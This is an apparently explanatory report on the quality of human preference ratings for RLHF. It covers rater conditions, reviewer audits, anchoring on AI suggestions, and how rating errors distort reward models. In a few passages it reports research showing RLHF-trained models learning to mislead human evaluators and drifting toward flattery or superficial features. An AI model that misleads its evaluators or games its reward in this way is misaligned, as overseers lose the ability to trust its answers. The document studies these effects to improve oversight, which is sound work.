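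The rater also needs a chance to respond. The document that Cox quotes forbids reviewers from telling raters why they suspect AI, since this would make later AI use easier to hide. The reviewer can keep the list of signs private and still show the rater which ratings are in question. But asking the rater to defend old choices is a weak test, because people in Wu's experiment confidently justified answers they had rejected, and an honest rater may have forgotten the comparison. A better test would be to have the rater judge a few new comparisons on a call and explain each one.

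If the supplier still decides to remove the rater, someone who took no part in the decision should hear an appeal. The Fairwork project, which scores online work platforms, includes due process and appeals among its criteria, according to Raconteur. Records of suspicions about raters also need protection. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, citing Business Insider, reports that Scale AI managed projects for major clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and in some cases edit.

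Workers describe procedures that fall well short of this. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that 31 percent of 160 US data workers surveyed in 2025 said they had been suspended, and 88 percent of those workers were not paid during the suspension. A former worker on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, described being suspended for three months for "violating community guidelines". The worker emailed support, received what looked like an automated reply, and regained access only because a manager intervened.

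### Time limits, unclear scoring and poor training

The survey's publishers have a position on these issues. TechEquity campaigns on the tech industry's effects on workers, and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) represents staff and contractors at Google's parent company. They recruited participants through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The sample also includes people in jobs other than preference rating, such as content moderation. The survey's percentages may therefore not apply to raters in general, but participants' accounts suggest how honest people come to submit bad ratings.

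In the survey, 69 percent of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of these said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former Outlier worker described projects that allowed about five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At the reading speed of the raters who agreed in the mouse-tracking experiment, reading two 1,000-word answers would take over ten minutes. The blurred text in that experiment probably slowed them down, but five minutes would still be very little time.

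The Guardian spoke to ten current and former employees for an investigation that Casilli excerpts. In it, a GlobalLogic rater had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. An anonymous contractor told Bianet that a client had sharply cut the time for each task and that pay was withheld for work that ran over, so a rater who stops to check a fact may lose the pay for the whole task.

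A reviewer who finds hurried ratings should check whether other raters are hurrying too. If almost everyone rushes the long comparisons, the time limit is probably too short, and replacing raters won't help. The developer could time careful raters during the trial run and use those times to set the limit and pay. If only one person rushes, it is better to start by talking with that person about their work.

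Scoring also confused workers. Only 14 percent of those surveyed found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker described having to reach 97 percent accuracy with almost no training and instructions that did not cover many of the answers. That target may be reasonable for items with clear, known answers, but it makes no sense if "accuracy" means agreeing with another person on ordinary comparisons, where careful people often differ. Raters would then have a reason to guess the reviewer's preference instead of recording their own.

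AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87 percent of workers regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never", and many said it happened only about once a month. Still, 46 percent said it happened several times a week or more. Some raters who turn to a chatbot may be trying to cope with a subject they don't understand. Removing them addresses the rule violation, but untrained replacements may face the same problem.

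Raters also need someone to answer their questions. The contractor who spoke to Bianet said that team leaders rarely replied about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and that colleagues feared one poorly rated task could end their work. Raters in that position have good reason to hide mistakes, including those that would have helped a reviewer find unclear guidelines.

### Whether shared strain could tilt ratings

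Working conditions might also affect the choices of honest, attentive raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could make raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance and unconditional validation. If many raters worked under the same strain, their choices could shift in the same direction.

This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that such a shift has occurred in preference ratings. They point instead to reports of psychological strain among content moderators, some of whom may work for the same suppliers as raters. Raters can also see distressing material themselves, in prompts about abuse or suicide.

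Their basic model is simple. If p is the share of ratings that would favour an answer without strain, f is the share made under strain and δ is the resulting change in preference, then the share observed is

p + f × δ

Suppose, for illustration, that unstrained raters split evenly between a reassuring answer and a more measured one, while strained raters choose the reassuring answer 65 percent of the time. If strained raters give a fifth of the ratings, the reassuring answer's overall share is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 53 percent. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove this three-point shift, and a reward model that fitted the ratings exactly would score the reassuring answer about 0.12 higher than the measured one.

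Shared conditions also make such a shift harder to measure. In another of their illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between people in the same group. Their ratings carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. Comparing raters with one another wouldn't reveal the shift, because people who have shifted together still agree.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will increasingly prefer unconditionally validating answers as their total exposure to distressing content grows. Testing this requires private records of who rated what and when. A new guideline, a new model or a change in the mix of prompts could also cause such a rise, so the audit would have to account for these. If preferences are stable once it has, the hypothesis becomes less plausible.

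An experiment would give clearer evidence. A developer whose raters already handle distressing prompts could randomly assign each rater to receive those prompts in either the first or second half of a shift. At the midpoint, both groups would judge the same ordinary comparisons. A consistent difference between the groups would be evidence of a short-term effect, though the experiment could not show the effects of doing this work for months.

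## Checking the reviewers

Reviewers can be as hurried as the raters they check. They miss some defects and flag some ratings that are sound. A developer who knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake can correct an audit's defect rate to account for them. Otherwise, a low rate could mean either good ratings or careless reviewers.

### Planted defects, double review and a panel

The developer can measure how many defects a reviewer catches by changing one thing in some sound ratings and putting them in the reviewer's queue unmarked. A reversed choice with the written reason left unchanged is easier to catch than a false claim added to the reason. The altered ratings shouldn't count against the original raters, and the developer has to remove them before training.

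*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a demanding version of this check, which OpenAI ran on computer code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then reviewed altered code without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code, yet the AI critics caught substantially more of the bugs.

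The planted bugs were harder to find than the ones contractors had caught in ordinary work, so a catch rate on planted defects may not hold for natural ones. The developer should calculate a separate rate for each defect type. If reviewers catch 95 percent of reversed choices but 50 percent of false claims, and natural defects are 30 percent reversed choices and 70 percent false claims, they catch 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5 percent of natural defects overall.

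Double review can estimate how many defects reviewers miss without planting any. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same 1,000 ratings. Excluding false alarms, reviewer A finds 42 defects and reviewer B finds 40, with 28 on both lists. A found 28 of B's 40, which suggests that A catches about 70 percent of all defects. If so, the ratings contain about 60 defects, since 42 is 70 percent of 60. Together the reviewers found 54, so about six remain. This estimate assumes that the defects A misses are no harder for B to find than the ones A catches.

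A panel of three people who know the guideline well is enough to settle cases where the two reviewers disagree. The majority decides, provided each member writes down a verdict before they discuss the case. Their decisions can go into the guideline as examples. The panel also needs to see some ratings that both reviewers passed, because both may have missed the same defect.

### Correcting the defect rate

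Suppose reviewers flag 6 percent of ratings as defective. Tests show that they catch 70 percent of true defects and wrongly flag 1 percent of sound ratings. If d is the true defect rate, c the catch rate and f the share of sound ratings that reviewers wrongly flag, then

flagged share = d × c + (1 − d) × f

Solving for d gives

d = (flagged share − f) / (c − f) = (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) ≈ 0.072

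The true defect rate is about 7.2 percent. In a batch of 10,000 ratings, about 725 would be defective. Reviewers who checked the whole batch would catch about 507 of these and wrongly flag 93 of the 9,275 sound ratings, for a total of 600 flags. About 218 defects would remain in the data, and raters would get feedback on a fault that isn't there for about one flag in six.

The correction also makes the estimate less certain. The earlier sample, with 12 flagged ratings in 200, had a 95 percent interval of 3.5 to 10.2 percent. Applying the formula to both ends gives a wider interval of 3.6 to 13.3 percent, even if the developer knows c and f exactly.

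The developer has to estimate the reviewers' error rates, and when defects are rare, a small error in f, the share of sound ratings wrongly flagged, can greatly change the corrected defect rate. If reviewers wrongly flag 3 percent of sound ratings instead of 1 percent, the true defect rate is 4.5 percent. If they wrongly flag 6 percent, all the flags could be false alarms. A test on 100 ratings known to be sound is too small to tell these cases apart. If reviewers flag one of the 100, the interval for f runs from 0.2 to 5.4 percent, and the corrected defect rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 8.3 percent.

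Having the panel recheck the flags takes less work. If reviewers flag 60 of 1,000 ratings and the panel upholds 51, the confirmed rate is 5.1 percent. Dividing by the catch rate of 70 percent gives 7.3 percent, which matches the first result apart from rounding.

Raw flag rates are also a poor way to compare suppliers that use their own reviewers. Suppose a second supplier's reviewers flag 4 percent of ratings and catch 45 percent of defects, with the same 1 percent false-alarm rate. The supplier's corrected defect rate is 6.8 percent, almost as high as the first supplier's.

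### Editing, arbitration and discussion

A developer can combine the judgements of several people in different ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | A reviewer sees the first rating and changes it if necessary | The first rating may sway the reviewer |
| Arbitration | Two people rate separately, and a third decides if they differ | It costs at least two ratings per comparison |
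| Discussion | People talk until they agree | The most forceful person may win |

*Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing* (Hansen, Schone and colleagues, 2013) tested the first two in a field experiment at FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation whose volunteers transcribe old records. Under arbitration, two volunteers transcribed each record separately and a third settled any differences. Under what the researchers call peer review, one volunteer checked and corrected another's transcript. Peer review took much less of the volunteers' time but was less accurate for some parts of the records.

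The choice of arbitrator also matters. Himes (2021) wrote in the FamilySearch forum thread *where do i find accuracy of indexing projects* that many arbitrators had received training or had already transcribed large numbers of records, such as 30,000. A talk published by the crowdsourcing platform FromThePage describes an archive's transcription project in which a third person also transcribes independently. If the third transcript matches either of the first two, it settles the difference. If it matches neither, staff choose among the three or write a new one. The speaker considered independent transcription the most accurate method.

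This evidence only partly applies to preference ratings. There are many ways to misread a surname, so two volunteers who separately write the same name are probably right, but two raters choosing between two answers will often agree by chance. A surname in an old record also has a correct reading, while many comparisons have no correct preference. In the earlier example, 69 percent of careful people prefer answer A, so two careful raters disagree 43 percent of the time, and each disagreement needs an arbitrator.

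If the arbitrator comes from the same population, the final verdict will favour A about 77 percent of the time. Arbitration therefore identifies the majority's favourite more reliably than a single rating, but it understates support for B, which wins about 23 percent of verdicts although 31 percent of the population prefers it. A developer using arbitration should therefore keep the two original ratings. The FamilySearch result applies best to the checkable parts of a rating, such as whether the rater's factual claims are true.

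The Guardian reported in 2025 that Google's raters at GlobalLogic held meetings to reach a consensus when their ratings didn't match. One worker said that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers. Casilli, a sociologist the newspaper interviewed, warned that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation can sway the group. These accounts don't show how often raters changed answers under pressure, but a rating changed that way looks the same in the data as one both raters believed.

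Discussion between raters is the quickest way to correct a rating when one of them has noticed an error the other missed, such as a wrong amount of stock in an answer. Raters can let disagreements about taste stand.

### Anchoring on a first answer

People who see an answer before judging for themselves tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. FamilySearch now uses an editing process that encourages anchoring. According to its *Get Involved* page, AI transcribes the records and volunteers then review the result.

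In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how strongly an AI's suggestions affect people on a subjective task. They recruited 410 people through Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and the 20 possible labels included "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

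| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and those that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap with labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions didn't save time, although people who saw them had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. The suggestions did make people more confident that they understood the task. Participants failed about 12 percent of the comprehension checks whether or not they saw suggestions, so inattention doesn't explain the shift.

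The suggestions could also change a study's conclusions. Without them, people labelled four excerpts as showing that someone based their vaccine decision on data. When people saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, they applied that label to 19 excerpts. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against people's labels. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against labels people made without suggestions and 0.79 against those they made with them.

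The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse, since people with 20 labels to consider may have overlooked some that they accepted once GPT-4 pointed them out. But the assisted labels were no longer an independent check on GPT-4. Similarly, reviewers who all see the same first rating may agree because of that rating and not because of the answers.

Hiding the first rating until the reviewer has reached a provisional verdict, as in the recipe example, should reduce anchoring. In the Hindustan Times, Tallam advises organisations buying AI to ask whether reviewers judged the raw answers independently or saw a model's suggestions first. A buyer of preference ratings could likewise ask whether reviewers judged the answers independently or saw the raters' choices first.

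### AI help for reviewers

AI can still help reviewers find errors that they would otherwise miss. An early test on real training data was OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues trained to quote passages from an answer and explain what was wrong with them. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time over human-written ones.

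CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the model flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent received similarly low ratings.

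The gap partly reflects which answers people looked at. The 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and these were probably worse than average. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers and the rest were all sound, the two results would imply the same overall rate. The test still shows that people had missed real faults, and that an AI critic can help a developer decide what to review.

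In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate, and the researchers compared the results with labels from high-quality human raters. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers measured its confidence as the share of usable judgements that matched its most common verdict. When this was 62 percent or less, as it was for 280 sentences, they used the human raters' majority verdict instead.

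| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One human rater, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with human raters deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with human raters seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work and found that the form of help mattered. On the 280 uncertain sentences, search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, raters' accuracy was 64.0 percent with this help and 61.5 percent without it, a difference too small to be reliable.

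Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 84 to 86 percent. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and showed no reliable gain overall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI.

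The quotations helped less as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters averaged 82.7 percent on the whole set, and showing raters the quotations no longer improved accuracy. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Practice may also explain part of the earlier gain from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, because the assisted raters worked later than the unassisted ones and some had already done the task. In the final round, the AI and unassisted raters together reached 90.3 percent.

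Newer models probably find more errors, but reviewers may be less inclined to question a more accurate assistant. For preference ratings, it seems best to show reviewers relevant passages and sources first, and the AI's opinion only after they have recorded their own. The developer can also test reviewers by planting some false AI criticisms. A reviewer who accepts eight out of ten of them adds very little to the AI's judgement. These tests should continue as reviewers gain experience, since help that is useful at first may become harmful within six months.

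### Errors that raters and reviewers share

A reviewer is most useful when they notice errors that the rater misses. Suppose raters and reviewers each catch 70 percent of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 9 false claims in 100. But suppose 20 of the 100 sound so plausible that neither doubts them, and each person catches 70 of the other 80. Even if their mistakes on those 80 were independent, both would miss about 21 of the 100, more than twice as many.

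Double review wouldn't reveal this. Two such reviewers would find 70 false claims each, with about 61 on both lists. The earlier calculation would then put the total at 80, missing the 20 that neither reviewer doubted. Planted defects would reveal the problem only if some were as plausible as those 20.

The results from Google DeepMind suggest that people often misjudge the same sentences. If each rater were right 75.1 percent of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right about 90 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, but the majority was right only 80.6 percent of the time.

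One reason raters miss factual errors is a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. People recruited through Prolific, who did not see these instructions, marked errors in the answers. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The recruits found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

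Separate groups rated how assertive the answers were and how good they were. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is the maximum. This alone doesn't show that a confident tone raises quality scores, because good answers may also sound more confident. The error counts are better evidence, although the researchers were checking their own hypothesis.

Attention checks don't screen out this kind of error. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different prompt, and raters correctly scored the misplaced answer lower over 97 percent of the time. But they also marked it as less factual, though answering a different prompt doesn't make an answer false. Their overall impression of the answer seems to have affected how they judged particular errors. A reviewer who fills in the same form may make the same mistake.

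Length can have a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and others in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39 percent of the time, although 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. These figures don't show how many of the preferred answers were wrong, but a long answer contains more claims to check and can look more thorough to both rater and reviewer.

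RLHF can make the problem worse by rewarding a model for answers that persuade people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people accepted wrong answers more often after such training. This false positive rate rose by 24 percent on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, and by 18 percent on APPS, a set of programming problems. The study involved 150 hours of human work, and it used ordinary reward signals, not ones designed to encourage deception. A reviewer's catch rate on an older model's answers may therefore overstate how many errors they would catch in a newer model's.

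Replacing the human reviewer with an AI doesn't necessarily remove shared errors. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing an AI with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples to decide whether it can replace human annotators. At least one model passed on nine of their ten datasets. But the standard test compares the AI's labels with human labels, so an AI that favours confident answers as much as the human annotators do could pass.

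### Experts, sources and running the code

To find shared errors, the reviewer needs information or skills that the rater lacked. For factual claims, they usually need a source. The reviewer could copy each claim out of the answer and look it up separately, which also removes much of the confident tone. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a relevant quotation helps at least people with little practice, though they warned raters that a genuine quotation may still come from an untrustworthy page.

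Running code can settle many disputes about whether it works, but only if someone chooses the right test. In one of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a program should open files only from a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. This code opens files inside the folder and refuses most others, so it would pass an obvious test. But it would also open files in "/safedir-old", a different folder whose name starts the same way, and a reviewer who doesn't know about this weakness is unlikely to test for it.

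Specialists help when reviewers lack the knowledge a task needs. McAleese and colleagues found that their contractors, despite years of programming experience, sometimes did not know particular Python libraries well enough. Hosking and colleagues similarly suggest using a selected group of trained and suitably rewarded annotators.

Specialists are expensive, but the developer can have them check a random sample of the ratings that ordinary reviewers passed to estimate how many defects the reviewers missed. In the earlier example, reviewers passed 94 percent of ratings, and confirmed defects made up another 5.1 percent. If specialists find defects in 10 of 100 passed ratings, the true defect rate is about 0.94 × 10% + 5.1% = 14.5%. That is twice the corrected estimate of 7.2 percent and means the reviewers caught about 35 percent of defects instead of 70 percent.

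## What rating errors do to the reward model, and what repair gains

Random rating errors, such as misclicks, favour no particular kind of answer and tend to cancel out over many ratings, so they mostly weaken the signal that a reward model learns from. Systematic errors, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer, teach the model to reward the wrong thing. Two batches of ratings with the same defect rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm, and a repair that works on one may do nothing for the other.

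### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose careful people would prefer answer A to answer B by 90 to 10, but 20 percent of ratings record the opposite of the rater's careful choice. A rater who guesses on 40 percent of comparisons produces this error rate, since half the guesses are right by chance. Of every 100 ratings, A receives 0.8 × 90 = 72 correct ones and 0.2 × 10 = 2 mistaken ones, so the recorded split is 74 to 26.

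In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. The gap should be ln(90/10), or about 2.2, but the reward model learns a gap of ln(74/26), or about 1.05. It still ranks A first, but with less confidence.

When raters choose between two responses and most prefer A, randomly reversing a share ε of the ratings shrinks A's lead over 50 percent to 1 − 2ε times its true size. If people prefer A by 55 to 45, about 380 ratings bring the 95 percent margin of error down to A's lead of five points. If 20 percent of ratings are reversed, the lead is only three points, and matching it takes about 1,070 ratings, or 2.8 times as many. For near-even pairs, the number of ratings needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

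| Random error | A 90–10 preference looks like | Gap learned | Ratings needed on near-even pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90–10 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82–18 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74–26 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66–34 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58–42 | 0.32 | 25× |

Few developers collect hundreds of ratings of one pair, but a reward model combines evidence from many similar comparisons, so the multiplier gives a rough idea of how much information errors remove from a whole dataset. By this measure, 10,000 ratings with 20 percent random error are about as informative as 3,600 error-free ones.

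### Errors in the test set

Developers usually test a reward model on ratings they kept out of training, and count how often it scores the chosen answer higher. Those ratings contain errors too. If the reward model agrees with careful people 90 percent of the time and 20 percent of the test ratings are randomly wrong, its measured accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent, and a perfect reward model's would be 80 percent.

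Random errors in the test ratings make two reward models look closer in accuracy than they are. If 20 percent of the ratings are wrong, a model that is right 90 percent of the time would score 74 percent and one that is right 85 percent of the time would score 71 percent, so a true difference of five points shrinks to three. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the true accuracy, which for the first model is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

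Systematic errors can make the test favour the wrong reward model. Suppose the 20 percent of wrong ratings all come from raters choosing the longer answer. A reward model that copied this habit exactly would score 100 percent, while one that always agrees with careful people would still score 80 percent.

### Systematic errors become part of the reward

Suppose raters treat the longer of two answers as if its score were 0.5 higher. When two answers are equally good, the longer one then wins 62 percent of the time. The reward model can't separate this bonus from real quality from the ratings alone, so it learns to score the longer answer 0.5 too high. If careful people would prefer the shorter answer by 60 to 40, its true lead is only about 0.41, so the reward model ranks it below the longer one.

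Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a bias toward longer answers. With 100 ratings of equally good pairs, the 95 percent interval for the longer answer's share runs from about 52 to 71 percent. With 10,000, it narrows to between 61 and 63 percent, so the estimate is more precise but still wrong. If shared strain shifts raters' preferences, as one hypothesis discussed earlier proposes, that effect would also persist.

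Training the main model against these scores can enlarge the error. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving far from the original model. In theory, the model that best balances score and penalty multiplies the original odds of each longer answer by e^(0.5/β). If the original model wrote long and short answers equally often, the trained model would write the long one 73 percent of the time with β at 0.5, and 99 percent of the time with β at 0.1. A habit that gave the longer answer 62 percent of the ratings could therefore lead the model to write the long answer almost every time. The same applies to flattery, which a model can easily add to any reply.

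Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, describe a related problem in reward models for generated video. Standard training teaches the model to score good videos above bad ones but doesn't limit how much scores can differ among good ones. Some videos with a superficial feature can therefore get extremely high scores, and the video generator learns to produce that feature. The researchers add pairs of acceptable videos and penalise the reward model for scoring them differently. This should limit how much a superficial feature can raise a score, but it can't correct for raters who wrongly mark a whole class of videos as unacceptable.

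### Experiments with deliberately wrong ratings

Researchers measure the harm from rating errors by reversing a known share of ratings before training. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a large reward model on human ratings and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, and the answer with the higher score in each pair counted as the better one. They corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of these choices and trained the smaller model on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), then measured how often its new answers outscored its old ones.

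When fewer than 30 percent of the choices were wrong, another ten points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, another ten points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45 percent errors but did harm with 50 percent. The multipliers in the table above suggest why the decline gets steeper. Going from 10 to 20 percent error less than doubles the number of ratings needed, while going from 30 to 40 percent quadruples it.

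Gao and colleagues tested purely random reversals and two kinds that fell mostly on close comparisons, and found that all three did similar harm at the same error rate. But none of the three favoured a particular kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't show that systematic errors would do no more harm.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) measured the accuracy of reward models instead of the quality of a final model, and found reward models even more tolerant of wrong labels. On several public datasets, accuracy hardly changed until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong. The reward models' predictions moved towards 50–50, but the models still ranked the answers in the same order, and accuracy depends only on that order. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, the confidence of a reward model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset even matched its accuracy more closely, with the average gap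 falling from 18.3 to 8.6 percentage points.

In 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues found less tolerance for wrong labels. Their reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3 to 75.7 percent when they replaced half the training labels with random ones, and to 53.2 percent when they replaced them all. A random label is correct about half the time, so replacing half the labels makes roughly 25 percent of them wrong. Accuracy on safety questions stayed above 74 percent except when every label was random, perhaps because one answer in those pairs is often clearly unacceptable.

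### Why the results differ

Afsharrad and colleagues trained on their data for five passes, which gives a model more chances to memorise individual mistakes. They also used ratings with several levels of strength, so the length of training may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

The pattern of errors matters too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a reversed label depend on features of the answers, including their length. As the share of reversed labels rose, accuracy fell sharply for every existing method in the comparison. A model can learn this kind of pattern and apply it to new answers, which it can't do with random reversals.

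A reward model's test accuracy is also only a rough guide to how good the final language model will be. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained the same language model with four reward models of about the same size. Three postgraduates then compared the resulting answers with the preferred answers in an existing dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on test labels | Trained model's answer won | Dataset's answer won |
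|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 2% |

Models trained with more accurate reward models generally gave better answers. But the model trained with Pythia had a win rate 22 points higher than the one trained with Ziya, though Pythia was less than two points more accurate. The four reward models also came from different projects, so they differed in more than accuracy. During training, the main model's average reward was highest with Beaver and lowest with Starling, the reverse of the final ranking. A developer therefore can't judge a reward model by how high its scores rise during training.

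All these experiments used models that are small by current standards, mostly with fewer than ten billion parameters. Larger models might more easily learn from a weak signal or memorise rating errors, and the experiments don't show which.

### Looking for errors in HH-RLHF

Researchers often look for wrong ratings in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on it, each with the data in a different order. For about 25 percent of comparisons, the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on those ratings.

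The researchers then sorted a separate validation set by the average score gap and had GPT-4 judge it in groups of 500.

| Validation comparisons | GPT-4 agreed with the rater |
|---|---|
| Reward models agreed most strongly with the rater | 95.6% |
| Average gap near zero | 54.4% |
| Reward models disagreed most strongly with the rater | 16.4% |

A reward model trained only on the most doubtful fifth of the training data did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing the labels in that fifth substantially improved the model.

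This shows that the doubtful labels conflict with the rest, but not that they are wrong. Suppose a quarter of careful raters prefer blunt answers and the others prefer gentle ones. The ten reward models would learn the majority's preference, and one trained only on the minority's ratings would do badly on a test set that mostly favours gentle answers. Reversing the minority's choices would then look like a successful repair. GPT-4's judgements are partly independent evidence, but they also reflect its own preferences.

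Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compared an ordinary reward model with repaired ones on three versions of the validation set. The ordinary model did best on the original human labels. On GPT-4's labels, and on the comparisons where GPT-4 and the raters agreed, its performance fluctuated more than that of the repaired models. The researchers conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to errors.

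If so, many of those errors can't have been random. Memorising random mistakes in the training data doesn't help a model predict different random mistakes in the test data. The ordinary model could gain from what it had memorised only if raters made similar choices in both sets, whether from a shared habit or from a real preference that the repair had removed.

The repaired reward models made reinforcement learning steadier in a test without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting answers to harmful prompts clearly better than those from ordinary training. The improvement was smaller on 100 ordinary requests for help.

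### A second check, by GPT-4

Liu, Yi and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better answer four times for each of 76,256 training comparisons in HH-RLHF.

| Result | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agreed with the rater at least three times | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 chose the other answer at least three times | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4 split two to two | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| The preferred answer was toxic | 634 | 0.8% |
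| The answers were identical, or one was empty | 602 | 0.8% |

The last group contains definite defects, which simple software could find. The 27.5 percent measures disagreement with GPT-4, and some of those disagreements are probably GPT-4's mistakes. If GPT-4 were wrong on 15 percent of comparisons, independently of the raters, the first two rows would imply that raters were wrong on about 20 percent. If GPT-4 were wrong on 25 percent, they would imply that raters were wrong on 8 percent.

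The instructions to GPT-4 may also have affected the count. The published prompt always puts the rater's preferred answer first, so any bias GPT-4 has towards the first or second answer would raise or lower its agreement with raters. The prompt also has GPT-4 weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, although the dataset has separate parts for the two. In the helpfulness part, a rater who chose the more helpful answer could have been following the guideline even though GPT-4 disagreed.

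The researchers removed the last three groups and trained two models with DPO on the cleaned data. On a mixed test set, the average score rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for one model and from −9.3 to −9.0 for the other. The scores came from Starling-34B, a reward model that had matched human judgements reasonably well in an earlier check. But Starling-34B also agreed with about 80 percent of the labels in the cleaned test set, so part of the gain may come from training the models towards the kinds of responses it already scored higher.

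### Five ways to repair a batch

The example below compares repairs when errors are random. A batch of 10,000 ratings contains 2,000 wrong choices. Software flags 2,500 ratings, 1,500 of them wrong, and misses the other 500 wrong choices. The last column uses the multiplier for near-even pairs.

| What the developer does | Ratings left | Error rate | Worth in error-free ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
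| Nothing | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Buys 2,500 more ratings of the same quality | 12,500 | 20% | 4,500 |
| Gives flagged ratings half weight | 10,000 | 14.3% by weight | 4,800 |
| Reverses flagged ratings | 10,000 | 15% | 4,900 |
| Discards flagged ratings | 7,500 | 6.7% | 5,600 |
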